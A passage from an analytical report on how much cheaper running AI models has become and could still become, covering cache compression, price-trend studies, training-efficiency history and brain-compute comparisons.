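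That gain would still far exceed the tenfold threshold for a breakthrough, but only for an operator that starts with a conventional cache and serves very long contexts. DeepSeek approached the gain in stages. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how much of it they already have.

The effect on quality appears small. DeepSeek reports only a marginal loss from the 4-bit cache, although it keeps the most recent tokens in 8 bits because they are more sensitive to rounding. Before post-training, the phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant, V4.1-Flash was comparable to V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding.

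V4.1-Flash is also an example of a smaller model replacing a large one. It uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes, about a third of V4-Pro's 49 billion. It uses only 8 billion for each token it reads, because most of the prompt passes through just half of its layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes the improvement partly to better training data. Distillation can also improve a small model. Epoch AI describes it as fine-tuning the small model on the outputs of a more capable one.

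V4-Flash, which uses 13 billion parameters per token, matches V4-Pro's reasoning only when it can think for longer, which offsets part of the compute saved by using a smaller model. It also scores lower than V4-Pro on tests of knowledge. V4.1-Flash still trails the largest models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

Models can also learn to use fewer tokens, which adds no copies but lets each copy do more work. Cutting answers short doesn't achieve this. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems with different limits on answer length. The model solved 93.2% with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 92.0% with 512, but only 51.6% with 256, because most answers broke off before the end. When Verma had the model reason before answering, the 256-token limit left no room for an answer, and accuracy fell to 8.4%. The model has to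 learn to reach the answer sooner, so DeepSeek penalises tokens during V4.1-Flash's training to control how much effort the model spends.

Developers can make some of these changes late in training. DeepSeek added the 4-bit cache to V4.1-Flash during post-training, and a company could teach an existing model to be brief then too. A new attention design or a new set of experts usually means training the model from the start. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens in batches of about 100 million, which took about 447,000 steps. At an assumed five seconds per step, this would take 26 days. More chips can shorten each step, within limits, but they can't run the steps in parallel because each step builds on the one before.

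Compute is a smaller obstacle for a model of this size. By the usual approximation, V4.1-Flash's initial training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of what OpenAI's inference chips could do in a day in autumn 2025. A company that discovered a much better design would therefore probably wait weeks or months for the extra copies, mostly because training, further tuning and testing take time. Once the model was ready, the number of copies could rise as quickly as the company could load the model onto its chips.

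### Why the gains do not multiply

An operator could combine 4-bit numbers, speculative decoding, better code and a compressed cache. It would be wrong to multiply the gains, however, because each technique speeds up only part of the work. If a technique makes a share f of the cost k times cheaper, the total gain is

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/k)

If a technique makes the part of a model's work that uses 60% of the compute ten times more efficient, the same chips can run about 2.2 times as many copies: 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.06). Even if that 60% were eliminated, they could run only 2.5 times as many. To allow ten times as many copies, a single technique must apply to more than 90% of the compute.

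The share f depends on what each technique reduces and on how people use the model. For example, an agent that mostly reads gains little from speculative decoding, and prompt caching helps little when the prompt is short and the output is long.

| Technique | What it reduces | Works on a finished model? |
|---|---|---|
| Better code | Time chips spend waiting for one another | Yes |
| 4-bit parameters | Memory and traffic for parameters; arithmetic only on newer chips | Yes |
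| Speculative decoding | Memory traffic per token written, in exchange for more arithmetic | Yes, with a separate draft model |
| Prompt caching | Arithmetic in prefill | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic per token | No |
| Compressed and sparse attention | Size of the cache, and the work of consulting it | Mostly no |
| Smaller model | Parameters and arithmetic | No |
| Training for brevity | Tokens per task | After further training |

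In the example with 100,000-token contexts, the caches fill most of the memory, so shrinking the parameters makes room for few extra copies. Storing the parameters in 4 bits reduces their size 3.6-fold, from 140 GB to 39 GB, but raises the number of copies by only 20%, from 15 to 18. If the operator also compresses the caches eightfold, about 146 copies fit. That is just under ten times the original number, while multiplying the two reductions would give almost 29 times.

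Techniques can also use the same idle capacity, so one can reduce the gain from another. With 15 copies, the eight chips have enough spare arithmetic capacity for speculative decoding with four guesses to deliver its full 3.4-fold gain, if the draft model took no time to run. With 120 copies and a compressed cache, arithmetic takes 6 of the 24 milliseconds in each step. Checking four guesses requires processing five tokens per copy, which raises the arithmetic time to 30 milliseconds. Arithmetic then becomes the limit, and the gain drops to 2.7-fold.

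Sometimes one technique makes another more valuable. A mixture-of-experts model that needs 10,000 copies in a batch can't reach that number with conventional caches of 33 GB each, because the caches alone would fill about 4,100 H100s. If the caches took 890 bytes per token, all 10,000 would fit on twelve. Changing the experts and the attention together can therefore help more than either change alone, but it requires training a new model.

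## How fast has running a model become cheaper, and how large were the biggest steps?

AI companies rarely disclose what it costs them to run a model, but they publish what they charge, so most estimates of inference efficiency start from prices. Researchers pick a score on a test and track how quickly the price of the cheapest model that reaches it falls. Prices also reflect chip costs and profit margins, so software accounts for only part of the fall.

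### The price of a fixed score

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study that first appeared in November 2025, calculates what it costs to run a model on a whole benchmark. It multiplies the number of tokens the model used by the price per token, which corrects for models that have a lower price per token but use more tokens. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025 and come from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a site that tracks what providers charge. The token counts come from Epoch AI and cover three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering).

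For each benchmark, the study fits the equation

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) + β₂ × t

where s is the model's score as a fraction and t is time in years. The middle term stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores can change only a little. β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price for models with the same score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price.

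Among the remaining models, the price of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year in science (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year in mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for software engineering is 4.7-fold a year, but it comes from only 13 price points, and its interval doesn't rule out a rise in prices.

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that prices fell faster, by 47% a quarter or 13-fold a year, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, which Epoch AI published in September 2026. Their article summarises Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), which covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics problems and 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles.

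Comparing just two models can suggest a much faster fall in price. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with a model OpenAI released on 31 January 2025. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, which Epoch AI calculates is 725 times less. That is a fall of about 90-fold a year, seven times Roodman and Bye's own average. They call the earlier model o3, but 31 January 2025 is the release date of o3-mini, a smaller model.

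The rate also depends on how long ago models first reached a given score. The price of reaching that score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for an ability no rival offers, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped models by science score. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

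### How much of the fall is software

To separate the effect of better software from changes in sellers' profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' parameters, so many firms can offer the same model and none can charge much more than it costs to run. Among open models, the price of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year in science and 4.7-fold in mathematics. The science rate is close to the rate for all models, but the mathematics rate is less than half the rate for all models, which suggests that sellers of closed models had been accepting lower profits.

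To remove the effect of better chips, the study then assumed that the hardware cost of a given amount of computation falls 30% a year, and divided the total yearly cost reduction by 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7). That leaves a 3.22-fold reduction a year in science, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and a 3.28-fold reduction in mathematics. These figures are the basis for the estimate that software makes running a model about three times cheaper each year.

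Correcting for hardware makes little difference if chips improve at the usual estimated rates. The price study cites a hardware source titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year". Dividing by 1.3 would put the software gain in science at 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the hardware improvement since 2023 at 49% a year, which would lower the gain to 3.1-fold. But these estimates leave out much of what makes a chip good at inference. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 1.8 times as much in a year as its 8-bit compute. If chips had improved that much faster for inference during the price study's period, the software gain in science would be only about 1.7-fold a year. Li's figures cover a later year, so this calculation shows how sensitive the estimate is but can't replace it.

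The choice of models matters even more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, not just those that improved on earlier ones, the software gain dropped to 1.9-fold a year in mathematics and 0.85-fold in science, a slight loss. In science, the price of a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year, more slowly than the cost of hardware. They think many developers had other aims, such as speed or skills that these benchmarks don't test. That is plausible, and a company trying to run as many copies as possible would choose one of the cheapest models anyway. Still, 3.2-fold is the pace of the most efficient models, and a typical developer's models may have improved much more slowly.

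The study supports its result by comparing it with a 3.1-fold efficiency gain that Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured with hardware held fixed. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they measured the gain between 2023 and 2025. If it took two years, the yearly gain was about 1.8-fold.

Epoch AI's newer data fit the threefold estimate better. If prices fall so fast at first because early profits are high, the slower 4.7-fold decline two years later should be closer to the fall in costs. Dividing 4.7 by Epoch AI's hardware figure of 1.49 leaves 3.1. The agreement could be a coincidence, since profits on older models can shrink too. Part of the fall in prices may also be a subsidy to users, because investors have let AI companies sell at a loss, as Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment under the article by Roodman and Bye.

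### Slower estimates

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, then used 21,024 posted prices to estimate how the price per token changed at a fixed capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.1- to 2.4-fold.

Zhu's index probably shows a slower fall mainly because it covers the whole market, including expensive models still on sale, while the faster estimates follow the cheapest model at each capability level. It also measures the price per token, not per finished task. Zhu could not establish that the price of a finished task had fallen at a fixed capability, but the token counts all came from one measurement in mid-2026 and the data covered few of the cheapest models.

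*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) also adjusts prices for capability, along with speed and several other features, but gives more weight to models that customers use more. Its price index fell by about 70% a year (3.3-fold) between February 2024 and October 2026.

| Estimate | Period | Yearly fall in price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Since 2023 | 13× | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score |
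| *The Price of Progress*, all leading models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3× in science, 11.7× in mathematics | Cheapest models for their score |
| *The Price of Progress*, open models, hardware removed | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3.2× in science, 3.3× in mathematics | Mainly software |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.3× | Tokens, weighted by use |
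| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× | Tokens across the market |

Only the third row removes the effect of hardware. Dividing the last two rows by 1.49 would leave 2.2-fold and 1.1-fold for software and profit combined. The third row is the most useful for counting copies because it accounts for the number of tokens a task takes and comes closest to what an efficient operator pays. Its figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

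All of these estimates depend on benchmarks, and developers may have trained their models on some of the test questions. A small model that has memorised the answers makes ability look cheaper than it is. Zhu found signs of this in six benchmarks. Removing those benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models but changed the estimated gaps between them. The estimated price decline became much slower under two of the three methods of handling measurement error. Under the third, which produced Zhu's main figure, the change was smaller and could have been zero.

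### Why prices fall in steps

The price of a fixed capability falls unevenly. In Zhu's data, half of the decline came in just two months, February and September 2025, and prices did not fall at all between January and July 2026. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Epoch AI's data, where the cost of a given score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026.

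These drops come from new models. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered Zhu's data in February 2025, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered in September. The prices of models already on sale barely moved in either month. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds the same pattern over a longer period. Weighted by use, the prices of existing models rose by about 11% a year, because two popular ones had started with promotional prices.

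Prices can drop suddenly even when no one has made a sudden discovery. A new model can combine a year of small improvements that customers don't see until it goes on sale. A small improvement can also lift a cheap model just past the score that researchers are tracking, so the recorded price plunges although the technology has barely changed. Researchers have to test discoveries one at a time to find out how large each one was, and they have done this mostly for training.

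### Training efficiency since 2012

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of published models and estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen roughly 2.8-fold a year. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 22,000-fold.

Later work has lowered that estimate. Whitfill (2025) argued that developers with more compute also tended to use better methods, so the historical data mix the two effects, and that correcting for this might cut the total to about a tenth. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained new models using the old designs, with and without each innovation, and estimated a total close to Whitfill's corrected one, at 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

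These gains lower the cost of creating a model, so they don't directly allow more copies to run. They are still the best record of how often AI research has produced very large improvements, and how large those improvements were.

### Retraining the old designs

Gundlach and colleagues started with a small Transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots. They changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) or the way the model represents the order of the tokens. They then measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. The compute-equivalent gain is the old version's compute divided by the new version's. If a new method needs 50 units of compute to match what an old one does with 100, its gain is twofold.

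Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain, and their benefits overlapped. Combined with the switch to the Transformer from the design that preceded it, they made small-scale training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate is still about 290 times larger.

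The missing gains could be real if some innovations work better at larger scale. To test this, the researchers trained models of several sizes. They compared the older LSTM (long short-term memory) design with a modern Transformer and with a "retro" Transformer that lacked several improvements made since 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and summarises everything it has read in a memory of fixed size. The largest model had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

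For each design, the prediction error falls with training compute C according to a power law:

error − floor = a × C^(−α)

The floor is the part of the error that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A larger α means that the design improves faster as compute grows. Setting the errors of an old and a new design equal gives the new one's compute-equivalent gain:

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

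If both designs have the same α, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. The modern and retro Transformers behaved almost exactly like this. The LSTM had a smaller α, so the Transformer's advantage over it grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extending the curves to the compute used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

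The other innovation whose value depended on scale was a new rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Kaplan advised developers to spend most extra compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that training text should grow as fast as parameters. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this change from published formulas, without retraining any models, and assumed that developers had followed the earlier advice.

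At 2023 levels of compute, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the estimated gains are:

| Change | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352× |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| Everything else the study counted | 2.6× |

The gains in the table multiply to a total of about 3,360, so the study compares them on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the first two rows make up 88% of the progress, and the Transformer alone makes up 72%.

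The figure of 352 is the least certain of the three. It extends curves fitted to very small models up to a scale at which nobody trains LSTMs, so small errors in α lead to large errors in the result. The researchers also had little published guidance on training large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the progress. Other estimates of the Transformer's gain at around 2017 levels of compute are also large. Ho and colleagues put the gain at 60-fold, and Sanderson and colleagues (2025) put it at 20 to 50-fold.

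The study therefore contains one breakthrough in eleven years, if a breakthrough is a gain above tenfold, as this report defines it. The Chinchilla rule was a large gain, and nearly everything else was routine engineering. One case is too few to calculate how often breakthroughs happen, and the study ends in 2023, before models that reason at length became common. But it does not support the idea that tenfold discoveries are a normal part of progress, even in a fast-growing field whose researchers had strong reasons to look for them.

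Even the one breakthrough, the Transformer, took years to reach its full effect. By the study's figures, its advantage over the LSTM grows 63% a year because developers train with about four times as much compute each year. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model has a constant twofold advantage, so the same series of models shows no progress over time. A long-run average such as 2.1-fold a year can therefore come mostly from one old idea combined with growing compute. That part of the gain would stop if compute stopped growing.

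The Transformer also shows that a breakthrough in training can make models harder to run. An LSTM's memory stays the same size however long the input is, while a standard Transformer needs a KV cache that grows with every token.

### OpenAI's savings in 2026

The largest sudden saving in inference reported in 2026 was at OpenAI. In a short news item on 30 June, *消息称OpenAI研发出新方案，可将推理成本减半*, TMTPost said that OpenAI engineers had told some colleagues earlier that month about several new optimizations that could cut the cost of running models by more than half. The information came from one unnamed person who knew about the discussions.

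The claim became firmer as other outlets repeated it. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half*, credited *The Information*, a technology news site, and wrote that the engineers "claim to have figured out a way" to halve the cost. *OpenAI压缩推理成本50%，对外发动价格战、对内严守机密* (龙), which cites the same outlet, reported that they had already halved it. All three articles appear to go back to the same reporting, so they don't confirm one another. A method that engineers have described to colleagues may also work less well once it serves millions of users.

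Secrecy makes the claim hard to check. 龙 quotes Steph Palazzolo, a reporter at *The Information*, who called the method "secret sauce" that OpenAI did not want to share even with its other employees, for fear that rivals would copy it. That precaution would make sense if the saving were real and easy to reproduce, but outsiders can't tell which models the method applies to or how it affects their quality.

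If the report is right, the gain is just over twofold, at the bottom of the "large" range. The number of extra copies depends on how many models the gain applies to. If it halved the compute needed to run models that had used half of OpenAI's inference compute, the company could run only a third more copies overall, since 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.33.

OpenAI's price cuts are easier to verify than its costs because its prices are visible to customers. In July 2026, the company cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and in September it introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half price. The July cut lets a customer buy five times as many tokens for the same money, but that doesn't mean OpenAI's chips could produce five times as many.

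The price of using a model can fall by more than the cost of running it. Suppose a company charges $1.00 for a quantity of tokens that costs it $0.30 to produce. Its engineers halve the cost to $0.15, and it lowers the price to $0.20 to win customers from a rival. The price has fallen by 80% and the company still makes a profit, but the same chips can run only twice as many copies. The company could also have cut the price to $0.20 without any technical progress, by accepting a loss.

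The July cut was unusual because models already on sale rarely become much cheaper. Since the model didn't change, the lower price must reflect cheaper serving, lower profit or both, not a smaller or better-trained replacement. The reported optimization would fit cheaper serving. OpenAI was also building an inference chip with Broadcom that would reduce costs by about 50%, according to a 24 June headline on the site that published 龙's article. Any saving from that chip would not count as a software gain.

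The September price is even weaker evidence about serving costs, because GPT-6 Sol and Luna were new models. They could be cheaper to run because of a smaller design, better training or the June optimizations, and it's impossible to tell from the price alone how much each contributed. If they use more tokens per task, part of the saving disappears.

Price cuts like these also affect the measured trends. If Roodman and Bye's $0.0004 figure for GPT-5.6 Luna already includes the July cut, that one decision accounts for a factor of five in the 725-fold fall they report.

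### A tenfold gain on the trend

At 3.22-fold a year, a tenfold gain takes

ln 10 ÷ ln 3.22 ≈ 2.0 years

so a tenfold breakthrough would deliver two years of software progress at once. The uncertainty in the yearly rate carries over to this figure. At the top of the interval, 6.75-fold a year, the breakthrough would be worth 14 months of progress, and at the bottom, 1.54-fold, more than five years.

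The same trend increases efficiency by about 10% in a typical month. A company that matched it with a fixed stock of chips could run about three times as many copies after a year and ten times as many after two. OpenAI's reported halving would equal about seven months of that trend if it applied to every model the company runs.

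## How much cheaper could running a model still become?

Ten more years of software progress at 3.22-fold a year would let the same chips run about 120,000 times as many copies. Nobody knows whether today's models waste enough computation for that to be possible. The main reason to think they might is that the human brain can do things no model can and may need only modest computing power. The main reasons for doubt are limits, some mathematically proven, on the designs companies use now.

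### What the brain shows

If a brain does the equivalent of 10^14 FLOP/s, one H100, which does about 10^15, could in principle do the thinking of ten people. At full speed, the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could do the thinking of 160 million people. If they used 5% to 30% of their capacity productively, as Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI, they could do the thinking of 8 to 48 million.

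These numbers depend entirely on a very uncertain estimate of the compute needed to match the human brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

Carlsmith's preferred method counts signals between brain cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 connections between cells, called synapses, and each carries a signal roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second, and allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Another method starts from the retina, whose function is better understood, and scales up to the whole brain. The result depends on how much computation the retina does. An old estimate by the roboticist Hans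 Moravec implies 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, while modern neural networks that predict the retina's output imply 10^16 to 10^20.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues for the low end in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He counts 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second at one FLOP each, then allows for a further reduction of perhaps 100-fold because engineers could program the brain's method directly instead of simulating its cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. The analogy is sound, but Byrnes doesn't justify the figure of 100.

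| Computing power of a brain | Brains per H100 at full speed | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 100 | Bottom of Carlsmith's main range |
| 10^14 | 10 | Byrnes, as "more than enough" |
| 10^15 | 1 | Carlsmith's best guess at what is enough |
| 10^17 | 1/100 | Top of Carlsmith's main range |
| 3 × 10^17 | 1/300 | Median of 108 forecasts on the site Metaculus, early 2023 |
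| 10^21 | 1/1,000,000 | Carlsmith gives under 10% to needing more |

Even a correct estimate of the brain's computing power would not show the minimum an AI model needs. Carlsmith compares making such an estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough but not how few would do. A machine built for one kind of work might need much less computing power than a brain. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who observed that a program far smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess. People probably use the brain's computing power more effectively in science and engineering than in chess, but nobody knows by how much.

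Epoch AI's estimate of compute per token implies that GPT-5 uses 5 × 10^12 to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s when writing 50 tokens a second. That is already less than the 10^14 FLOP/s estimate for the brain, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-5 could run on less compute. It does suggest that an AI copy using 3 to 20 times as much compute as GPT-5 could be as capable as a person, or 33 to 200 times as much if the brain figure is 10^15.

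### Estimates of the remaining room

The gap between brains and models looks wider in training. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden of Forethought start from this number to estimate how far software could improve after AI has fully automated AI research. They conclude that training efficiency could still rise by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16.

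They assume that the first AI able to do all of this research will take 10^28 FLOP to train, 10,000 times as much as a human lifetime of learning. Because both numbers are uncertain, they put the gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. They then ask how much better than a human an ideal learner could be, and list seven possible improvements:

| Improvement on human learning | Assumed gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
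| Much more data than a person can take in | 10 to 100,000× | Extrapolation from the Chinchilla rule |
| Studying only what is relevant | 3 to 10× | Rough count of a researcher's study time |
| Better study material | 3 to 300× | Guess |
| No biological constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100× | Guess |
| Combining the traits of the ablest people | 3 to 10× | Guess, from differences between people |
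| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30× | Guess |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10× | Guess |

Only the first row rests on a detailed calculation. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model should train on about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as a parameter, and a person takes in one piece of data a second for thirty years, the brain gets about two million times less data than it should under this rule. Extending the Chinchilla formulas that far suggests that a learner trained on the recommended amount of data could match the brain with about 30,000 times less training compute. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that a brain may follow quite different rules.

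Multiplying the low ends of the seven ranges gives a gain of about 7,000 times, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude. Multiplying the high ends gives 14 orders of magnitude, which the authors cut to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the earlier step gives a total of 6 to 16.

The estimate looks more rigorous than it is. It feeds a simulation that draws thousands of possible futures from precise ranges, but Davidson and Houlden give no reason why a better learning algorithm should bring a gain of at most 30 times and not 300 or 3 million. The cut from 14 orders of magnitude to 10 removed a factor of 10,000 because the total felt too high, and that factor is larger than the entire low estimate for surpassing the brain. They acknowledge that the range involves "a fair amount of guesswork". Listing the guesses is useful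 because readers can replace any they disagree with and see what changes. But the range is too weakly supported to show that a large saving exists.

Davidson and Houlden's estimate also measures how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute. The number of copies depends instead on how little compute is enough for a capability that models already have. There is probably less room to reduce that compute, because a model can shrink only so far before it can no longer do the job. The largest such reduction they cite is about 100-fold in three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

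*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a more recent case with a similar total. Nanochat, a small open project, can train a model for $73 that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 might come from better learning methods (5), better code (2.5) and better data (8), which multiply together, though Byrnes offers this split only as a plausibility check.

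### Turning cheaper training into copies

A method that trains a given capability with less compute usually also allows a smaller model, so the same hardware can run more copies. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, D grows in proportion to N, so training compute grows with N². If a new method reaches the same capability with a quarter of the training compute, and N and D shrink in proportion, the model has half as many parameters and needs half the compute per token. If only N shrinks, the model has a quarter of the parameters and needs a quarter of the compute per token. Davidson and Houlden therefore count a fourfold gain in training efficiency as a two- to fourfold gain in running efficiency.

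A k-fold training gain would allow between √k and k times as many copies. A tenfold gain would allow 3.2 to 10 times as many, and a million-fold gain would allow a thousand to a million times as many.

The rule must fail well before the top of the 6-to-16 range. It implies that a gain of sixteen orders of magnitude in training efficiency would bring at least eight in running efficiency. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and dividing that by 10^8 leaves 16,000. At 16 bits each, those parameters would take up 32 kilobytes, about as much as 5,000 words of plain text. No training method could fit the knowledge stored in V4-Pro into that space.

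The √k rule applies to a company that wants only cheaper copies of the same quality. Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold gain in effective compute might yield 1,000 times as many copies assumes that some of the gain also goes to making the copies faster and more capable. The estimate comes from Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which proposes that each tenfold gain yields three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a twentyfold rise in rank among human professionals, for example from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th.

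Six such steps multiply the number of copies by about 730 (3^6), which Greenblatt rounds to 1,000, and their speed by about 4 (1.25^6). Greenblatt starts from 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth best human AI researcher, and ends with 20 million much better ones at 200 times human speed. Greenblatt describes this as one speculative way to divide the gain, and possibly not the best. The estimate is for AI that can already automate AI research, so it may not hold for current models.

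Under Greenblatt's rule, a tenfold gain in effective compute would only triple the number of copies. To run ten times as many, a company would need a roughly 125-fold gain.

### Limits within today's designs

Some savings have an obvious limit. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes points out that chips can't be more than 100% busy and a stored parameter can't take up less than one bit, so this kind of engineering can't deliver tenfold gains indefinitely. Byrnes guesses that it might make a crude early system 20 times as efficient, but a system that engineers have already worked on for months only about three times as efficient.

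If OpenAI's chips do useful arithmetic 5% to 30% of the time, perfect use would multiply their output by 3.3 to 20. No operator will get the full gain, because much of the time chips spend waiting comes from reading memory, which better scheduling can't eliminate.

Going from Nvidia's 4-bit format, which uses about 4.5 bits per parameter, to a single bit would shrink the memory the parameters need by a factor of about 4.5. Developers can get below an average of one bit by deleting some parameters or making several share one stored value. But with long contexts, the gain in copies would be small. Eight H100s that hold 15 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model with 100,000-token contexts would hold only 19 if the parameters took no space.

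Quality may fall long before parameters are reduced to one bit each, since the smaller K2-Horizon models lost accuracy at about 4 bits. Shrinking a model and storing its parameters at lower precision both use up the same redundancy, so a developer that has done one will save less by doing the other.

The size of each parameter also limits how much information a model can store. A billion 4-bit parameters can hold at most 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, however well the developer trains them. In practice they hold less factual information than that, because they must also encode grammar and skills. The limit applies to storage, not arithmetic, so a mixture-of-experts model can store a lot while using only a small part of its parameters for each token. A model can also look facts up in a database instead of memorising them.

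Byrnes estimates that everything a person has learned comes to less than 100 billion bits, which would fit in 25 billion 4-bit parameters. V4-Pro has 64 times as many. If that estimate is right, a much smaller model could store as much knowledge as a person has, though perhaps not as much as V4-Pro stores.

Developers have made the KV cache much smaller per token, but twice the text still takes twice the memory. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) explains that sharing keys and values among parts of the model does not change this. In *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, Haris and Onak (2025) proved that this growth is unavoidable for attention in general. Any algorithm that generates text with attention needs memory of order n × d, where n is the number of tokens so far and d is the number of values in each key, provided that d is at least of order log n. Real models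 seem to meet this condition, since a typical key has 128 values and the natural logarithm of n is only about 14 for a million tokens.

The theorem covers algorithms that must work for any keys and values. Haris and Onak also show that less memory can be enough when the data have a suitable structure, such as many zero entries. The theorem also doesn't fix the amount of memory per token. DeepSeek cut that amount 437-fold between its first model and V4.1-Flash, which is consistent with the theorem because the cache still grows with the text. The proof of linear growth therefore doesn't rule out another tenfold cut in memory per token.

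*Towards Tight Bounds for Streaming Attention* (2026) sets out to sharpen earlier results showing that memory can grow more slowly than the text if the operator accepts a small error, ε, and no key or query is longer than some limit r. (A query is the list of numbers that the model compares with each key to decide how much attention to give that token.) The limit matters because the weight on a token depends exponentially on how well its key matches the query. If neither is longer than r, no token can outweigh another by more than a factor of e^(2r²), so attention can't pick out one token and ignore the rest. In the earlier results, the best algorithm's memory use grew in proportion to 1/ε, but the proven minimum mostly did not depend on ε, so it was unclear whether high accuracy requires that much memory.

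Proofs of this kind concern the worst case, which may never occur in real models. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* that the hardest cases in recent proofs need queries that point in exactly the same direction as a key, which doesn't happen in real models. They therefore assumed that queries and keys are always nearly at right angles, and found an algorithm that uses close to the least memory possible under that assumption. Their hardest case has the same lopsided geometry that researchers observe in real models. This makes it less likely that real caches are much easier to compress than the theory suggests, although it doesn't prove that any particular model's cache is hard to compress.

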